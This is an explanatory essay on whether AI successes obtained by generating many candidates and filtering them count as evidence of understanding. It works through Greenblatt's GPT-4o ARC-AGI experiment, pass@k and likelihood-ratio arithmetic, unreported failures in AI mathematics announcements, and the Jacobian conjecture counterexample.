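# Whether success through generate-and-select counts as evidence of understanding

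## Generate-and-select and what is meant by understanding

Generate-and-select is a method of solving problems by producing many candidate solutions, testing them, and keeping those that pass. Computer scientists also call it generate-and-test. A locksmith who tries every key on a ring uses it, and so does a drug company that screens ten thousand compounds for one that kills a bacterium. Evolution by natural selection follows the same pattern, with mutation producing variants and the environment removing most of them. Language models, the programs behind chatbots, have made the method easy to use for any problem whose answers a computer can check, because they can write thousands of different attempts at the same task.

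If generate-and-select produces one correct attempt in several thousand, did anything understand the problem? A 2024 experiment is a good place to start because all of its parts are visible.

### The ARC-AGI experiment

ARC-AGI is a collection of visual puzzles that the AI researcher François Chollet devised to resist memorisation. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids of coloured cells, usually three, and one unstated rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. For example, a light blue patch may cover part of a pattern in the first grid, and the second grid shows the missing part. The solver must then produce the exact output grid for a new input grid. Many of the puzzles are easy for people, but Chollet argued that language models failed at them because the models do not put together new programs for each task as they encounter it.

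In *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o*, Ryan Greenblatt (2024), a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, had OpenAI's model GPT-4o write about 8,000 Python programs for each puzzle. GPT-4o wrote some 5,000 of these after receiving the puzzle as an image and in several text versions, with instructions to reason about the rule and then express it in code. An ordinary computer ran every program on the example inputs, and a program passed if its results matched all the example outputs. Filtering the programs this way required no insight into the puzzles, since the computer only checked whether two grids were the same.

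The surviving programs then ran on the new input. Their outputs sometimes differed, because more than one rule can fit three examples, so Greenblatt took a majority vote and submitted the three most common outputs, the number of guesses the benchmark's original rules allowed. The filter selected programs that fit the examples, without access to the right answer for the new input. Fitting the examples is good evidence that a program will be right on the new input, but does not guarantee it.

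The method solved 50% of a random sample of 100 puzzles from the public test set, with a standard error of five percentage points. It solved 72% of a sample of the easier training puzzles, compared with 85% for online crowd workers.

The number of programs accounts for only part of this. Greenblatt's first prompt, with 1,024 programs per puzzle, scored 25%. GPT-4o often misread the grids and could not read the colours on any grid larger than twelve cells by twelve, so he added text listing which cells formed connected shapes and which changed between input and output. With that text and new worked examples in the prompt, the same number of programs scored 30%. Pooling the programs from all the prompts, about 5,000 per puzzle, raised the score to 37%. The largest gain came from revision. Greenblatt took the twelve most promising failures on each puzzle, gave GPT-4o each program's output alongside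 the correct output, and asked for repairs, about 3,000 in all. This raised the score to 50%. He extrapolated that reaching 50% without revision would have taken 100,000 programs per puzzle with the best prompt and 1.5 million with the first.

Commenters disputed the "SoTA" (state of the art) in the title, pointing out that an earlier solver had scored about as high on the same public puzzles. Greenblatt wrote that he would not have made the claim had he known. Others noted that the public puzzles are on the code-sharing site GitHub, and so were very probably in GPT-4o's training data. Greenblatt doubted that this mattered much, and later pointed to results on a less exposed set of puzzles.

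Scores have since risen far above 50%. By July 2026 a model was getting 89.0% on the original benchmark at two cents a puzzle, according to *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731*, a results page from ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, gave the winning score in this year's contest on the harder ARC-AGI-2 as 91.25%, up from 24.03% a year earlier. The 2024 method is still in use. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, described a system in which several agents write transformation programs and test them, and which scored 87.22 on the ARC-AGI-2 public leaderboard.

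### The parts of the process

The argument over who or what deserves credit for the 50% is easier to follow with names for the parts.

The generator is whatever produces the candidates. Here it was GPT-4o, working from a prompt of about 30,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) that included worked examples Greenblatt had written by hand. The selector is whatever decides which candidates to keep. Here it was the comparison with the example grids, followed by the vote. In other settings it may be a proof checker, a suite of software tests, a human editor, or the generator itself, picking among its own drafts.

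The budget is the number of candidates the generator produces before the selector chooses one. Greenblatt's was about 8,000 per puzzle. Researchers working on language models often use two related measures. The first-attempt rate, or pass@1, is the chance that a single candidate is correct. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k candidates is correct, whether or not anyone can pick it out.

Retention means storing what the selector kept so that it shapes later candidates. Greenblatt's method had little of it. The twelve near misses shaped the revisions within a puzzle, but GPT-4o carried nothing over to the next one. Greenblatt himself retained more. He tried different sets of worked examples on puzzles outside the reported sample and kept the sets that did best, which amounts to a second round of generate-and-select run by a person. Newer systems store more. For ARC-AGI-3, a successor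 that replaces the grid puzzles with small games whose rules the player must discover, Frieder's agents write confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts to files that stay available as play continues.

### Three answers

The post also appeared on Redwood Research's blog, where a reader found it "kind of odd" to attribute the intelligence to GPT-4o instead of to Greenblatt's "own cleverness in reshaping the problem to be easier". The reader wrote that Greenblatt had built a larger system with the model as one component, and that the model does not build systems. Greenblatt replied that some of the credit was his and some was GPT-4o's. He said the result would have been much worse without his careful tuning, and that he would have had no result without GPT-4o or a model about as good.

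He argued that a child nobody had taught would make a poor programmer, so some of the credit for a programmer's skill goes to society and some to the programmer's brain. Similarly, a person who could not see would struggle with ARC puzzles until someone supplied a tool for reading the grids. He also granted that one can build a system around people that takes most of the interesting intelligence out of their work, which is more or less what the reader suspected he had done with GPT-4o. Someone replied in the thread that the child is the wrong comparison, because a child learns from teaching, whereas GPT-4o forgets everything when a new session starts. Only the teaching material accumulates, and if anything learns, it is the model and the material together.

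Behind this exchange stand three different views of where the success came from.

One view is that the generator understood the puzzles at least a little, because a selector can only keep what the generator proposes, and 6,000 random Python programs would contain nothing worth keeping. Greenblatt argued that GPT-4o must have learned something from the examples in its prompt, since scoring 50% requires at least some learning on each puzzle and picking the best of a few thousand programs does not count as learning. He thought the learning was weak, because otherwise he would not have needed thousands of samples. He wrote of "learning" and "intelligence", so concluding that GPT-4o understood the puzzles takes a further step.

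Another view is that the selector deserves the credit. GPT-4o produced many programs, most of them wrong, and nothing in the procedure required it to know which were right. Checking them against the examples produced the answer. The credit then goes to whoever supplied the test, meaning Chollet for the examples and Greenblatt for running them as checks. This is close to the blog reader's complaint, but crediting the selector is not the same as crediting the human. By his own account, Greenblatt spent most of his effort on prompts and on making the grids legible, which improved the generator, while the filter was the easy part.

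The remaining view is that the search explains the success, because if enough programs are tried, one of them will fit. Readers of the post called the method "fancier brute forcing" and "more luck" than reasoning, and the history of the benchmark gives them some support. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) recounts that the best entries in a 2020 contest on ARC puzzles enumerated chains of ready-made grid operations until one matched the examples. The designers of ARC-AGI-2 later removed or reworked puzzles that such methods could solve too easily. *MADIL* (2025) extends the criticism to language models, arguing that massive generation is a form of brute-force search and so the opposite of the efficiency that marks intelligence. In an interview quoted in *Hey Pentti, We Did (More of) It!* (2025), Chollet said that "extremely crude, basic, brute force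 program iteration" can solve ARC at human level if one has the right programming language for the job. Whoever designs that language has already put a good deal of knowledge about grids into it.

Greenblatt responded that sampling from GPT-4o is very far from real brute force, and that people differ from it in degree, since they too consider several ideas before settling on one. One sceptic said they would change their mind if the method used fewer than 500 programs per puzzle and scored competitively with people on unseen puzzles. Greenblatt replied that it had scored 36% on the test puzzles with about 256 programs each. The sceptic reported changing their view only slightly. There is no agreed number of programs at which search stops looking like luck, and how the number sampled affects the evidence needs separate treatment.

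The same dispute arose again in September 2026 over a much stronger model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the model scored 62.7% in the foundation's standard harness (the software that connects a model to a task) and 99.9% in a harness that preserved its reasoning between moves. Constantin (2026) took one side in the headline *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*. ARC Prize publishes both scores and labels each with its conditions.

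### Understanding, knowledge, competence and capability

Part of the trouble is that these arguments use "understand" in several senses. Philosophers mostly use it to mean grasping why something is so, beyond having the right answer. In Duncan Pritchard's standard example, a fire officer tells a child that faulty wiring caused the fire that burned down the child's house, and the child believes it. The child now knows why the house burned down but doesn't understand why, having no idea how wiring could start a fire. Alison Hills describes what the child lacks as a set of abilities, including explaining the matter in one's own words and drawing the right conclusion in a similar case.

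That suggests a working definition of understanding as a grasp of why something works. A person or system shows understanding by explaining why the thing works, saying what would change if conditions changed, and using that knowledge in new cases. Someone who understands the light blue patch puzzle can state the rule, say what the answer would be if the patch were elsewhere, and make up another puzzle of the same kind.

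Knowledge requires less than understanding. It takes a true belief with good grounds, which can be someone else's word or an answer key. Competence is a stable ability to get tasks of a certain kind right, with or without a grasp of why the answers are right. A pocket calculator is competent at long division. Capability is what a system can reliably bring about under stated conditions, whatever the process. Greenblatt's system of prompts, model, filter and vote had the capability to solve about half of the public test puzzles with 8,000 programs per puzzle. GPT-4o on its own, with one try, had a much lower competence at the same task. Neither fact settles whether GPT-4o understood any given puzzle.

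Some definitions of understanding are less demanding. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, tie understanding to finding a short program that reproduces the data. Their solver, which contains no neural network, scores 13.33% on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at a tiny fraction of a cent per puzzle. This definition is attractive because compression can be measured. But if understanding were only compression, any search that found a short enough program would count as understanding by definition, leaving little to ask about generate-and-select.

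Measurements show a gap between producing the right answer and grasping the rule. *Procedural Refinement by LLM-driven Algorithmic Debugging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) argues that the main difficulty of ARC puzzles is finding a rule that holds in new cases, rather than producing a plausible final grid. *PotARCin* (2026) tests for this gap directly by adding five tasks to each puzzle: definition, classification, generation, editing and inversion. On the original ARC training puzzles, Gemini 3.1 Pro at a low reasoning setting produced the right grid 89.1% of the time but passed all five added tasks only 58.2% of the time. For Claude 4.6 Opus, the figures were 87.6% and 37.6%.

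Some of that drop is expected because five tasks give more chances to fail than one. If Gemini's passes had been independent, it would have passed all five tasks on 40.0% of puzzles. It did so on 58.2%, so its passes cluster by puzzle. This would happen if the model had the rule for some puzzles and lacked it for others, though some puzzles may just be easier on all five tasks.

### A real success and weak evidence

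None of this makes Greenblatt's 50% any less real. The grids were correct, and someone who only wanted correct grids would have no complaint. What a success shows about understanding is a separate matter, and it depends on how likely the same success would have been without any. In terms of odds:

odds of understanding after the success = odds before × P(success given understanding) ÷ P(success without it)

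Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system that grasps a rule solves the puzzle 95% of the time, and that a system that does not grasp it, but has thousands of tries and a good filter, solves it 80% of the time. The likelihood ratio is about 1.2, so someone who began by giving a system a 50% chance of grasping the rule should raise that to 54% after seeing it succeed. The success is only weak evidence of understanding.

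Several features of the experiment raise the chance of success without understanding. Greenblatt noted that some puzzles have one hard component with only a few sensible options, such as which of two colours to use. A solver with three submissions can try them all. A program can also fit three examples for the wrong reason and still produce the correct fourth grid.

Other features point the opposite way, because they made GPT-4o fail where it may well have found the rule. It misread the grids and made off-by-one errors in its code extremely often. If these mistakes were the main obstacle, many of the 8,000 programs were faulty versions of a rule the model had found, and the large number of samples made up for errors in reading the grids and writing code. When a reader on Redwood Research's blog asked about this, Greenblatt said he thought the main bottleneck was failing to identify the pattern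 and reason it through. He based this on working with the outputs and gave no count.

The 50% headline score doesn't show how often GPT-4o solved each puzzle. Greenblatt skipped the revision step for any puzzle on which 32 or more programs had already passed the filter, assuming that the vote would probably get those right. A puzzle that GPT-4o solved dozens of times and one that it solved once in 8,000 tries counted equally toward the score.

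## How the number of attempts changes what a success shows

Solving a puzzle on half of all tries is far stronger evidence of understanding than solving it once in 8,000 tries. A short calculation shows how much stronger, but it requires the number of failed attempts, which announcements of a success often leave out.

### The likelihood ratio

Suppose 1,000 solvers understand a problem but are careless and get it right on half of their attempts, while another 1,000 don't understand it and get it right by luck on 1 attempt in 1,000. If everyone makes a single attempt, about 500 of those who understand the problem will succeed, along with about 1 of those who don't. The odds are therefore 500 to 1 that a solver with a correct answer understands the problem.

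The figure of 500 is the likelihood ratio, which multiplies the prior odds. The hall held equal numbers of people who understand and people who don't, so the odds went from even to 500 to 1 in favor of understanding. If it had held 1,000 people who don't understand for every one who does, the same correct answer would have moved the odds from 1,000 to 1 against understanding to 2 to 1 against, and luck would still be the more likely explanation. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio below 1 counts against understanding.

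Now give everyone more attempts. The easiest way to find the chance of at least one success is to work out the chance of none. If an attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, k of them all fail with probability (1 − p) multiplied by itself k times, so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

With 100 attempts each, nearly all of the 1,000 who understand succeed, but so do about 95 of the others, and the ratio drops to about 10 to 1. With 1,000 attempts each, 632 of the others succeed and the ratio is 1.6 to 1. At Greenblatt's budget of about 8,000 attempts, the ratio would be 1.0003 to 1, so a success would be almost no evidence of understanding.

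These figures apply to a report of the form "solved within k attempts". A report that gives the attempt on which the first success came is far more informative. For the first success to come on attempt t, the solver must fail t − 1 times and then succeed:

ratio = (0.5^(t − 1) × 0.5) ÷ (0.999^(t − 1) × 0.001)

The success contributes a factor of 500. Each failure contributes a factor of 0.5 ÷ 0.999, or about one half, so nine failures reduce the 500 to about 1.

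| Attempt number | Ratio if "solved within this many" | Ratio if "first solved on this one" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 500 |
| 5 | 194 | 31 |
| 10 | 100 | 1.0 |
| 20 | 50 | 0.001 |
| 100 | 10 | effectively 0 |
| 1,000 | 1.6 | effectively 0 |

The columns differ because "solved within 100" covers everything from a success on the first attempt to a fluke on the last. If a laboratory knows the success came on attempt 20 but reports only that its model succeeded within 100, it turns evidence of 1,000 to 1 against understanding into evidence of 10 to 1 in favour. The report is true, but it omits the 19 failures, which carried most of the evidence. The order of the attempts doesn't affect the ratio. One success and nine failures, for example, always give a ratio of about 1.

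The ratio compares only the two kinds of solver in the hall. Ten successes in 100 attempts give a ratio near 1, but either kind would be very unlikely to produce that record. A solver with a partial grasp who succeeds a tenth of the time would be much more likely to produce it.

The other caution is that the result depends on the 1 in 1,000 figure. If luck succeeded on only one attempt in a billion, a success within 1,000 attempts would still favour understanding by about a million to one. A thousand tries will open any three-digit combination lock but almost certainly won't guess a long password. The sceptic who wanted Greenblatt to use fewer than 500 programs per puzzle was therefore asking for a threshold that the number of attempts can't provide on its own. Objecting that a success took thousands of tries also requires an estimate of how often luck would have succeeded.

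### Estimating the rate from samples

In practice nobody knows p. The standard way of estimating pass@k comes from Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, the paper that introduced Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing programs. They generated n samples for each problem, counted the c correct ones, and computed

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

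where C(n, k) is the number of ways of choosing k things from n. The fraction is the share of all possible batches of k samples that contain no correct one. Suppose that 1 sample in 10 is correct and k is 5. Half of all batches of five include the correct sample, so the estimate is 50%. The tempting shortcut is to put the observed rate of 10% into the earlier formula, which gives 41%. Chen and colleagues showed that this shortcut is biased. It works as if the same sample could turn up twice in a batch, and so it tends to come out too low.

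The estimator can give a weak solver a respectable score. One correct sample in 200 gives an estimated pass@100 of 50%, the same score that the careless solver who has understanding gets at pass@1.

The pass@k estimator also needs samples that are separate attempts, and a reasonably large n compared with k. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) criticises evaluations that count the test cases within a single submission as separate attempts. A program that passes eight of its ten tests is one failed attempt, but entering it into the estimator as eight successes in ten gives a pass@5 of 100%.

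### When attempts are not alike

The calculation in the hall assumed one level of difficulty and independent attempts. Real problems differ in difficulty, so Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, compute pass@k for each problem and then average the results. Averaging the success rates first can make pass@k look much too high. Chen and colleagues printed three example problems that Codex solved in a single sample at rates of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. The average rate is 36%, and if every problem had that rate, pass@10 would be 99%. For the actual three, pass@10 is 63%, because ten attempts barely help with the hardest.

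Codex's overall results on 164 programming problems show the same thing on a larger scale. Codex solved 28.8% of them with one sample each and 70.2% within 100. If all the problems had been equally hard, 14 samples each would have been enough to solve 99% of them. Many must therefore have had success rates close to zero. Kazdan and colleagues model this spread of success rates with a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1, and note that pass@k at large k depends almost entirely on the curve's shape near zero.

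A run of failures is therefore partly evidence about the problem, or about some obstacle unrelated to understanding. Suppose a solver who understands has a one in ten chance of misreading the problem at the start, and that the misreading persists and cuts the success rate from 50% to 5%. A success on the first attempt still favours understanding by 455 to 1. But a first success on attempt 20, which was 1,000 to 1 against understanding in the simpler model, now favours it by nearly 2 to 1. The ratio turns clearly against understanding only after many more failures, reaching about 29 to 1 against by attempt 100. An early success is still strong evidence of understanding, but the evidence from a moderate run of failures depends on what else could have gone wrong for a solver who understood. GPT-4o, for example, often misread its grids.

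Independence can fail in either direction. A model set to always give its most likely answer will give the same one a hundred times. Those copies count as one attempt, so a success still has a ratio of 500. To make many attempts useful, developers raise the sampling temperature, which makes outputs more varied. For one of the smaller Codex models, Chen and colleagues found that the best temperature was 0.2 for a single sample and 0.8 for a hundred.

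Attempts can also build on one another. Kazdan and colleagues exclude such cases from their model, such as repairing code after seeing what happened when it ran. Greenblatt's revision step worked this way, and so does most human problem-solving. Nine failures followed by a success may then show someone coming to understand the problem, but under the halving rule, that progress would count as evidence of luck.

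### Choosing among people and problems

The formula also applies when the attempts come from different people. Suppose 1,024 people each call ten coin flips in advance. Each has a 1 in 1,024 chance of calling all ten correctly, so on average one of them will, and the chance that at least one does is 63%. A gifted forecaster who calls 90% of flips correctly would have a perfect run 35% of the time. For a forecaster chosen before the flips, a perfect run is therefore 357 times as likely if they are gifted as if they are guessing. If we know only that someone in the crowd had a perfect run, the ratio cannot exceed 1.6, because a crowd with no gifted members would produce one 63% of the time.

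The winner's ten correct calls are just as strong evidence about the winner when 1,023 others were guessing too, because the ratio for that one person is still 357. The crowd should change the starting odds. If one person in a thousand has the gift, the winner now has about a 26% chance of having it. A reader who hears only about the winner and starts from even odds ends up almost certain that the winner has it. The remedy is to test the winner on ten more flips, because someone who was merely lucky has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of calling them all correctly.

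Someone who reads only about the problems an AI system solved can't tell how often it failed. Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, said in Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* that models were achieving "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures". Tao (2026) added in *Mathematics in the age of AI* that announcements often omit the number of attempts, the computing power used and the amount of human help. When OpenAI announced solutions to ten long-standing problems that August, at under $2,000 each, Willison (2026) pointed out that the company had not said how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without solving them.

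Even a careful public record may not show how many problems were attempted. Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician, posed more than a thousand problems, and volunteers keep a wiki of AI work on them. According to the survey *From Solvers to Research* (2026), the wiki doesn't count the problems attempted, and it mixes full solutions with partial, wrong and unchecked ones. The survey also warns against inferring a success rate from a study that ran Google's Gemini on 700 Erdős conjectures and reported 13 outcomes. Some of the 13 were solutions already in the literature, and the 700 were classed as "open" based on a website's labels.

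Several studies do give a full denominator:

- Tao and three colleagues tried AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that evolves computer programs, on 67 problems. Quanta Magazine reported that it improved on the best known result for 23, matched it for 36 and fell short on the rest.
- Tsoukalas and colleagues ran a proof-searching system over all 353 Erdős statements then available in a public collection of formal conjectures, and it resolved nine.
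- The same group's system resolved 44 of about 500 conjectures drawn from an encyclopedia of number sequences. As *OEIS Open* (2026) recounts, Gemini had chosen the 500 partly as "good candidates for automated theorem-proving", so the denominator was a friendly one.
- *First Proof Second Batch* (2026) tested four systems on ten unpublished research problems and had referees grade 39 solutions. Seven problems received at least one passing grade. That figure pools four systems, which makes it closer to a pass@4 than to the success rate of any one of them.

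*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes announced AI solutions as "a numerator without a denominator". Bloom, who runs the website that collects the Erdős problems, picked 68 open conjectures in advance for their interest and difficulty. Five models each had one attempt per conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours, and had to produce a proof or disproof that the proof checker Lean would accept. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra resolved two conjectures, and the other four models resolved none.

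Adamczewski and Bloom made further, less systematic attempts with GPT-6 Astra, often with bigger budgets, and reported the failures as well. The model resolved one conjecture in 6 of 6 attempts, another in 4 of 4, a third in 2 of 4, and two more in 1 of 3 each. On 56 others it failed in all 172 attempts. The conjectures almost certainly differed in difficulty, because at the overall success rate of about 7% (14 of 192 attempts), six successes in six attempts would happen about once in seven million times. The failures on the 56 conjectures are weak evidence that the model cannot resolve them, since it made only about three attempts at each. A model with a 20% chance of resolving a given conjecture would fail three times in a row about half the time.

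GPT-6 Astra disproved the conjecture in all six attempts, which looks like the strongest evidence of understanding in any of these studies. Luck certainly did not solve the conjecture, and the six disproofs contained three distinct arguments. But each attempt lasted up to several days, and the model could write a proof, submit it to Lean, read the errors and try again, so a single attempt may include a great deal of generating and selecting. The result shows that the model can reliably resolve this conjecture for between $47 and $271, but not how likely any one line of argument it tried was to be correct.

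OpenAI itself gave the number of problems behind its results in October 2026, when *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced a much larger set of results. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reported 722 papers in 372 groups, from about 4,000 problems. Dividing the number of groups by the number of problems gives a rate of 9%. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer's *On mass-produced math* (2026) noted that 63% of the 372 were full solutions, or about 6% of the problems. It compared the 9% with a rate of 45% from an earlier OpenAI announcement.

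Publishing the number of problems tried makes the results more convincing. With one attempt per problem, a solver who succeeds 1 time in 1,000 would solve about 4 of the 4,000, so luck of that kind can't explain 372 successes. But the same solver would reach 372 with 98 attempts at every problem, so the number of attempts per problem matters too. For open problems in mathematics, 1 in 1,000 is far too high an estimate of the chance of succeeding by luck. OpenAI said the average result took roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, which Leech and colleagues took to rule out the swarms of 10,000 agents behind an earlier result. However, that average excludes the model's thinking time on the 3,600 or so problems that yielded no result.

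### Prediction and accommodation

Philosophers of science have long argued over the similar question of whether data support a theory better when the theory predicted them than when someone built the theory to fit them. They call the second case accommodation. Dmitri Mendeleev's 1869 periodic table fitted some sixty known elements, but many chemists took it more seriously after others discovered gallium and scandium, whose properties he had predicted. John Maynard Keynes thought prediction had no special merit, because the logical relation between a theory and the data is the same whichever came first.

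Patrick Maher's 1988 coin example makes that hard to accept. One person correctly predicts 99 flips and then predicts the hundredth. Another watches the same 99 flips, writes down a sequence that matches them, and adds a guess for the hundredth. Their sequences could be identical, yet almost anyone would rather bet with the first person.

In 2003, Roger White explained the preference for prediction in terms of how reliably the theorist chooses theories. Someone who sets out to fit known data will end up with a theory that fits even if their method of choosing theories is unreliable, so the fit is no evidence that the method is reliable. A successful prediction would be a surprising coincidence if the method were unreliable, so it is evidence that the method is reliable, and therefore evidence for the theory. White held that prediction keeps this advantage even for someone who can see the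 whole theory and all the data.

Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober defended a weaker claim in 2004. They argued that the danger in accommodation is overfitting, which means tailoring a theory so closely to the data that it captures accidents along with the pattern, as a curve drawn through every point of a noisy graph does. A successful prediction is a sign that the theorist avoided overfitting. If there is independent reason to think the accommodating theorist also avoided it, for example by penalising needless complexity, prediction has no advantage. Accommodation may even be better in that case, because it used more data.

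White's argument applies almost unchanged to generate-and-select, because it is a likelihood-ratio argument stated in words. If a search continues until something fits, the chance of a fit without understanding approaches 1, and so does the ratio (bottom of the middle column in the table above). White then infers the truth of the theory from the reliability of the method, a step that is often unnecessary in mathematics. A proof that Lean accepts is correct whether it came on the first attempt or the ten-thousandth, so the history of the search is evidence only about the prover.

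Predicting in advance is also a limited safeguard. All 1,024 coin-flip forecasters made honest predictions, but the winner's record still shows little because someone picked the winner afterwards. So even if a benchmark's answers are hidden from every model, a reader who sees only the best of many runs can be misled. Here Hitchcock and Sober seem closer to the truth than White. "Predicted" and "accommodated" are rough labels for how easily the fit could have come about without understanding. Someone who has the full record of attempts and a fair idea of the success rate by luck can work that out directly, without the labels.

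The distinction between accommodation and prediction is still useful when the record is incomplete, as it is for the ARC puzzles. The match between Greenblatt's surviving programs and the example grids is accommodation, and the revision step only added more of it. The grid for the new input was a prediction. The score counted only these grids, so the 13 points that revision added were a gain in successful predictions, with three guesses allowed for each. Some of the repaired programs must have captured something that held beyond the examples.

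## What the generator must already know

Greenblatt's filter could keep only programs that GPT-4o had written, so it could succeed only if GPT-4o wrote an acceptable one. If each candidate has probability p of being acceptable, the chance that N candidates include an acceptable one is at most Np, because the chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their individual chances. If one candidate in a billion is acceptable, a million candidates give at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, and a better selector cannot raise that limit.

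### Bits from the selector and bits from the generator

The limit is clearer when measured in bits. A bit is the information in the answer to one yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Picking one item out of N takes log₂ N bits, which is the number of times one can halve N before reaching 1. Choosing among 8,000 candidates therefore adds at most about 13 bits, choosing among a million adds at most about 20, and each doubling of the number of candidates raises the maximum by one bit.

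Suppose an answer depends on 100 yes-or-no choices, all of which must be right. Flipping a coin for each choice gives the right answer about once in 10³⁰ tries, and a computer testing a billion answers a second would need some 40 trillion years to test every possible answer. A generator allowed a million tries has a good chance of success only if it gets all 100 choices right about once in a million tries. That is about 10²⁴ times as often as coin flipping would, so the generator must supply about 80 of the 100 bits needed to specify the answer, and the selector supplies the other 20. With a billion tries, the generator would still have to supply about 70.

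These figures are upper limits. If half of all candidates are acceptable, a selector supplies only one bit, however many candidates it has to choose from. A lucky search can exceed the limit, but each bit beyond it halves the chance of success. The limit applies to a single round of choosing among finished candidates, and selection that builds up over many rounds can supply far more.

Researchers who work on language models use a related formula for best-of-n sampling, in which a model writes n answers and a scoring program keeps the one it rates highest:

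divergence ≤ log n − (n − 1)/n

The logarithm is natural, and the divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it compares the selected answers with the answers the model gives when it writes only one. The bound is 8.0 natural units, or 11.5 bits, for 8,000 answers and 18.5 bits for a million.

The bound is slightly below log₂ N because it is an average. An answer that outscores a fraction u of everything the model might write becomes n × uⁿ⁻¹ times as likely after selection. For the very best answer that factor is n, which gives the log n in the formula. Most selected answers score slightly below the very best, and averaging over them subtracts (n − 1)/n. Earlier papers treated the formula as exact, but Ahmad Beirami and colleagues showed in 2024 that it is an upper bound, because answers can tie or repeat.

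The formula measures how much selection changes the output, not how much selection improves it. A selector that always kept the alphabetically first answer would produce the same divergence as one that kept the best proof.

### No free lunch

If the generator has to supply 80 bits, no search procedure, however clever, can supply them for every problem. David Wolpert and William Macready showed this in 1997 with their "no free lunch" theorems. They considered searches that test candidates one at a time, can use the scores so far to choose the next candidate, and never test the same candidate twice. All such searches do equally well on average across every possible way of assigning scores to candidates.

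If a coin is equally likely to be in any of 1,000 boxes, finding it takes an average of 500.5 openings in any order, because opening an empty box doesn't indicate which of the others holds the coin. A search can do better only if the coin is more likely to be in some boxes than in others and the search opens those boxes earlier. A generator that reliably beats blind enumeration must therefore suit the problems it is solving, and there must be other possible problems on which it would do worse.

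That conclusion is weaker than it may sound, because nearly all the possible assignments of scores in Wolpert and Macready's average are patternless, with no description shorter than the full list of scores. Conjectures that mathematicians can state in a line do have short descriptions, and one method may well beat another on every problem anyone will care about. The theorems also assume that a method learns nothing about the test except the scores it returns. But a mathematician can work out, before testing anything, where a counterexample can't be from the wording of the conjecture.

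The theorems also don't explain how a generator came to suit its problems. The fit may come from training, from evolution, or from a designer who picked the right programming language, as Chollet said of the crude searches that solve ARC puzzles. In this arithmetic, "knowing" means only that the generator produces good candidates more often than chance would. A generator could know a great deal in that sense without grasping why its candidates work.

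### The Jacobian counterexample

In July 2026 a language model produced an answer that seems far too hard to find by selection alone. The problem concerns polynomial maps, which take a list of numbers and return a list of the same length, calculating each output from the inputs by addition and multiplication. For example, one polynomial map turns (x, y) into (x + y², y), and another undoes it by turning (x, y) into (x − y², y).

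The Jacobian determinant of a map measures how much the map stretches areas or volumes near each point. Where it is not zero, the map is reversible close to that point, because no two nearby inputs give the same output. According to the Jacobian conjecture, if a polynomial map has the same non-zero determinant everywhere, another polynomial map undoes it everywhere. The conjecture had been open since 1939 when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, refuted it for three variables on 19 July (Gao, 2026, *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two*). He used the company's model Claude Fable 5 and announced the result in an X post that Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* called "tiny".

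The counterexample turns (x, y, z) into these three numbers:

(1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

2x − 3x²y − x³z

The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, but the inputs (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all give the output (−1/4, 0, 0), so the map has no inverse. A patient reader can check those three points by hand. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz had a computer-checked version within about a day (*Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, 2026).

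Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, concluded that brute force was "highly unlikely" to locate such a map because of the number of coincidences it seems to require. The map's highest-degree polynomial has degree seven, so the determinant could have degree as high as 18. A polynomial of that degree in three variables has 1,329 coefficients besides the constant term, and all of them must be zero. A generic degree-seven polynomial in three variables has only 120 coefficients to adjust.

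The figure of 120 counts the coefficients of one polynomial, and the map has three, so 360 coefficients are available. The three polynomials in the actual map have degrees seven, six and four, which reduces the counts to 679 conditions and 239 coefficients. The conditions still far outnumber the coefficients, so Tao's conclusion holds. However, it applies to a search through generic polynomials, and a search doesn't have to use those.

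### A smaller place to look

The map is far less surprising once one knows where it comes from. Tao's full explanation, on his blog What's new, starts from multiplication. A linear expression times a quadratic gives a cubic. A typical cubic has three different linear factors, and any one of them can serve as the linear expression while the other two make up the quadratic. Three different inputs therefore give the same output.

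Near any one input, though, the multiplication is reversible if the linear and quadratic expressions have no root in common and a rule fixes how constant factors are split between them. A small change in the cubic moves its roots only slightly, so it is still clear which root came from the linear expression. The multiplication is therefore reversible near each such input but not overall, which is the combination the conjecture ruled out.

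The polynomials being multiplied have five coefficients in total, and their cubic product has four. To get three inputs and three outputs, Tao fixed one quantity among the inputs and restricted the cubics to a three-dimensional slice. There are only three essentially different kinds of slice, and one of them works. So once someone has thought of multiplying polynomials this way, choosing the right slice takes less than two bits of information.

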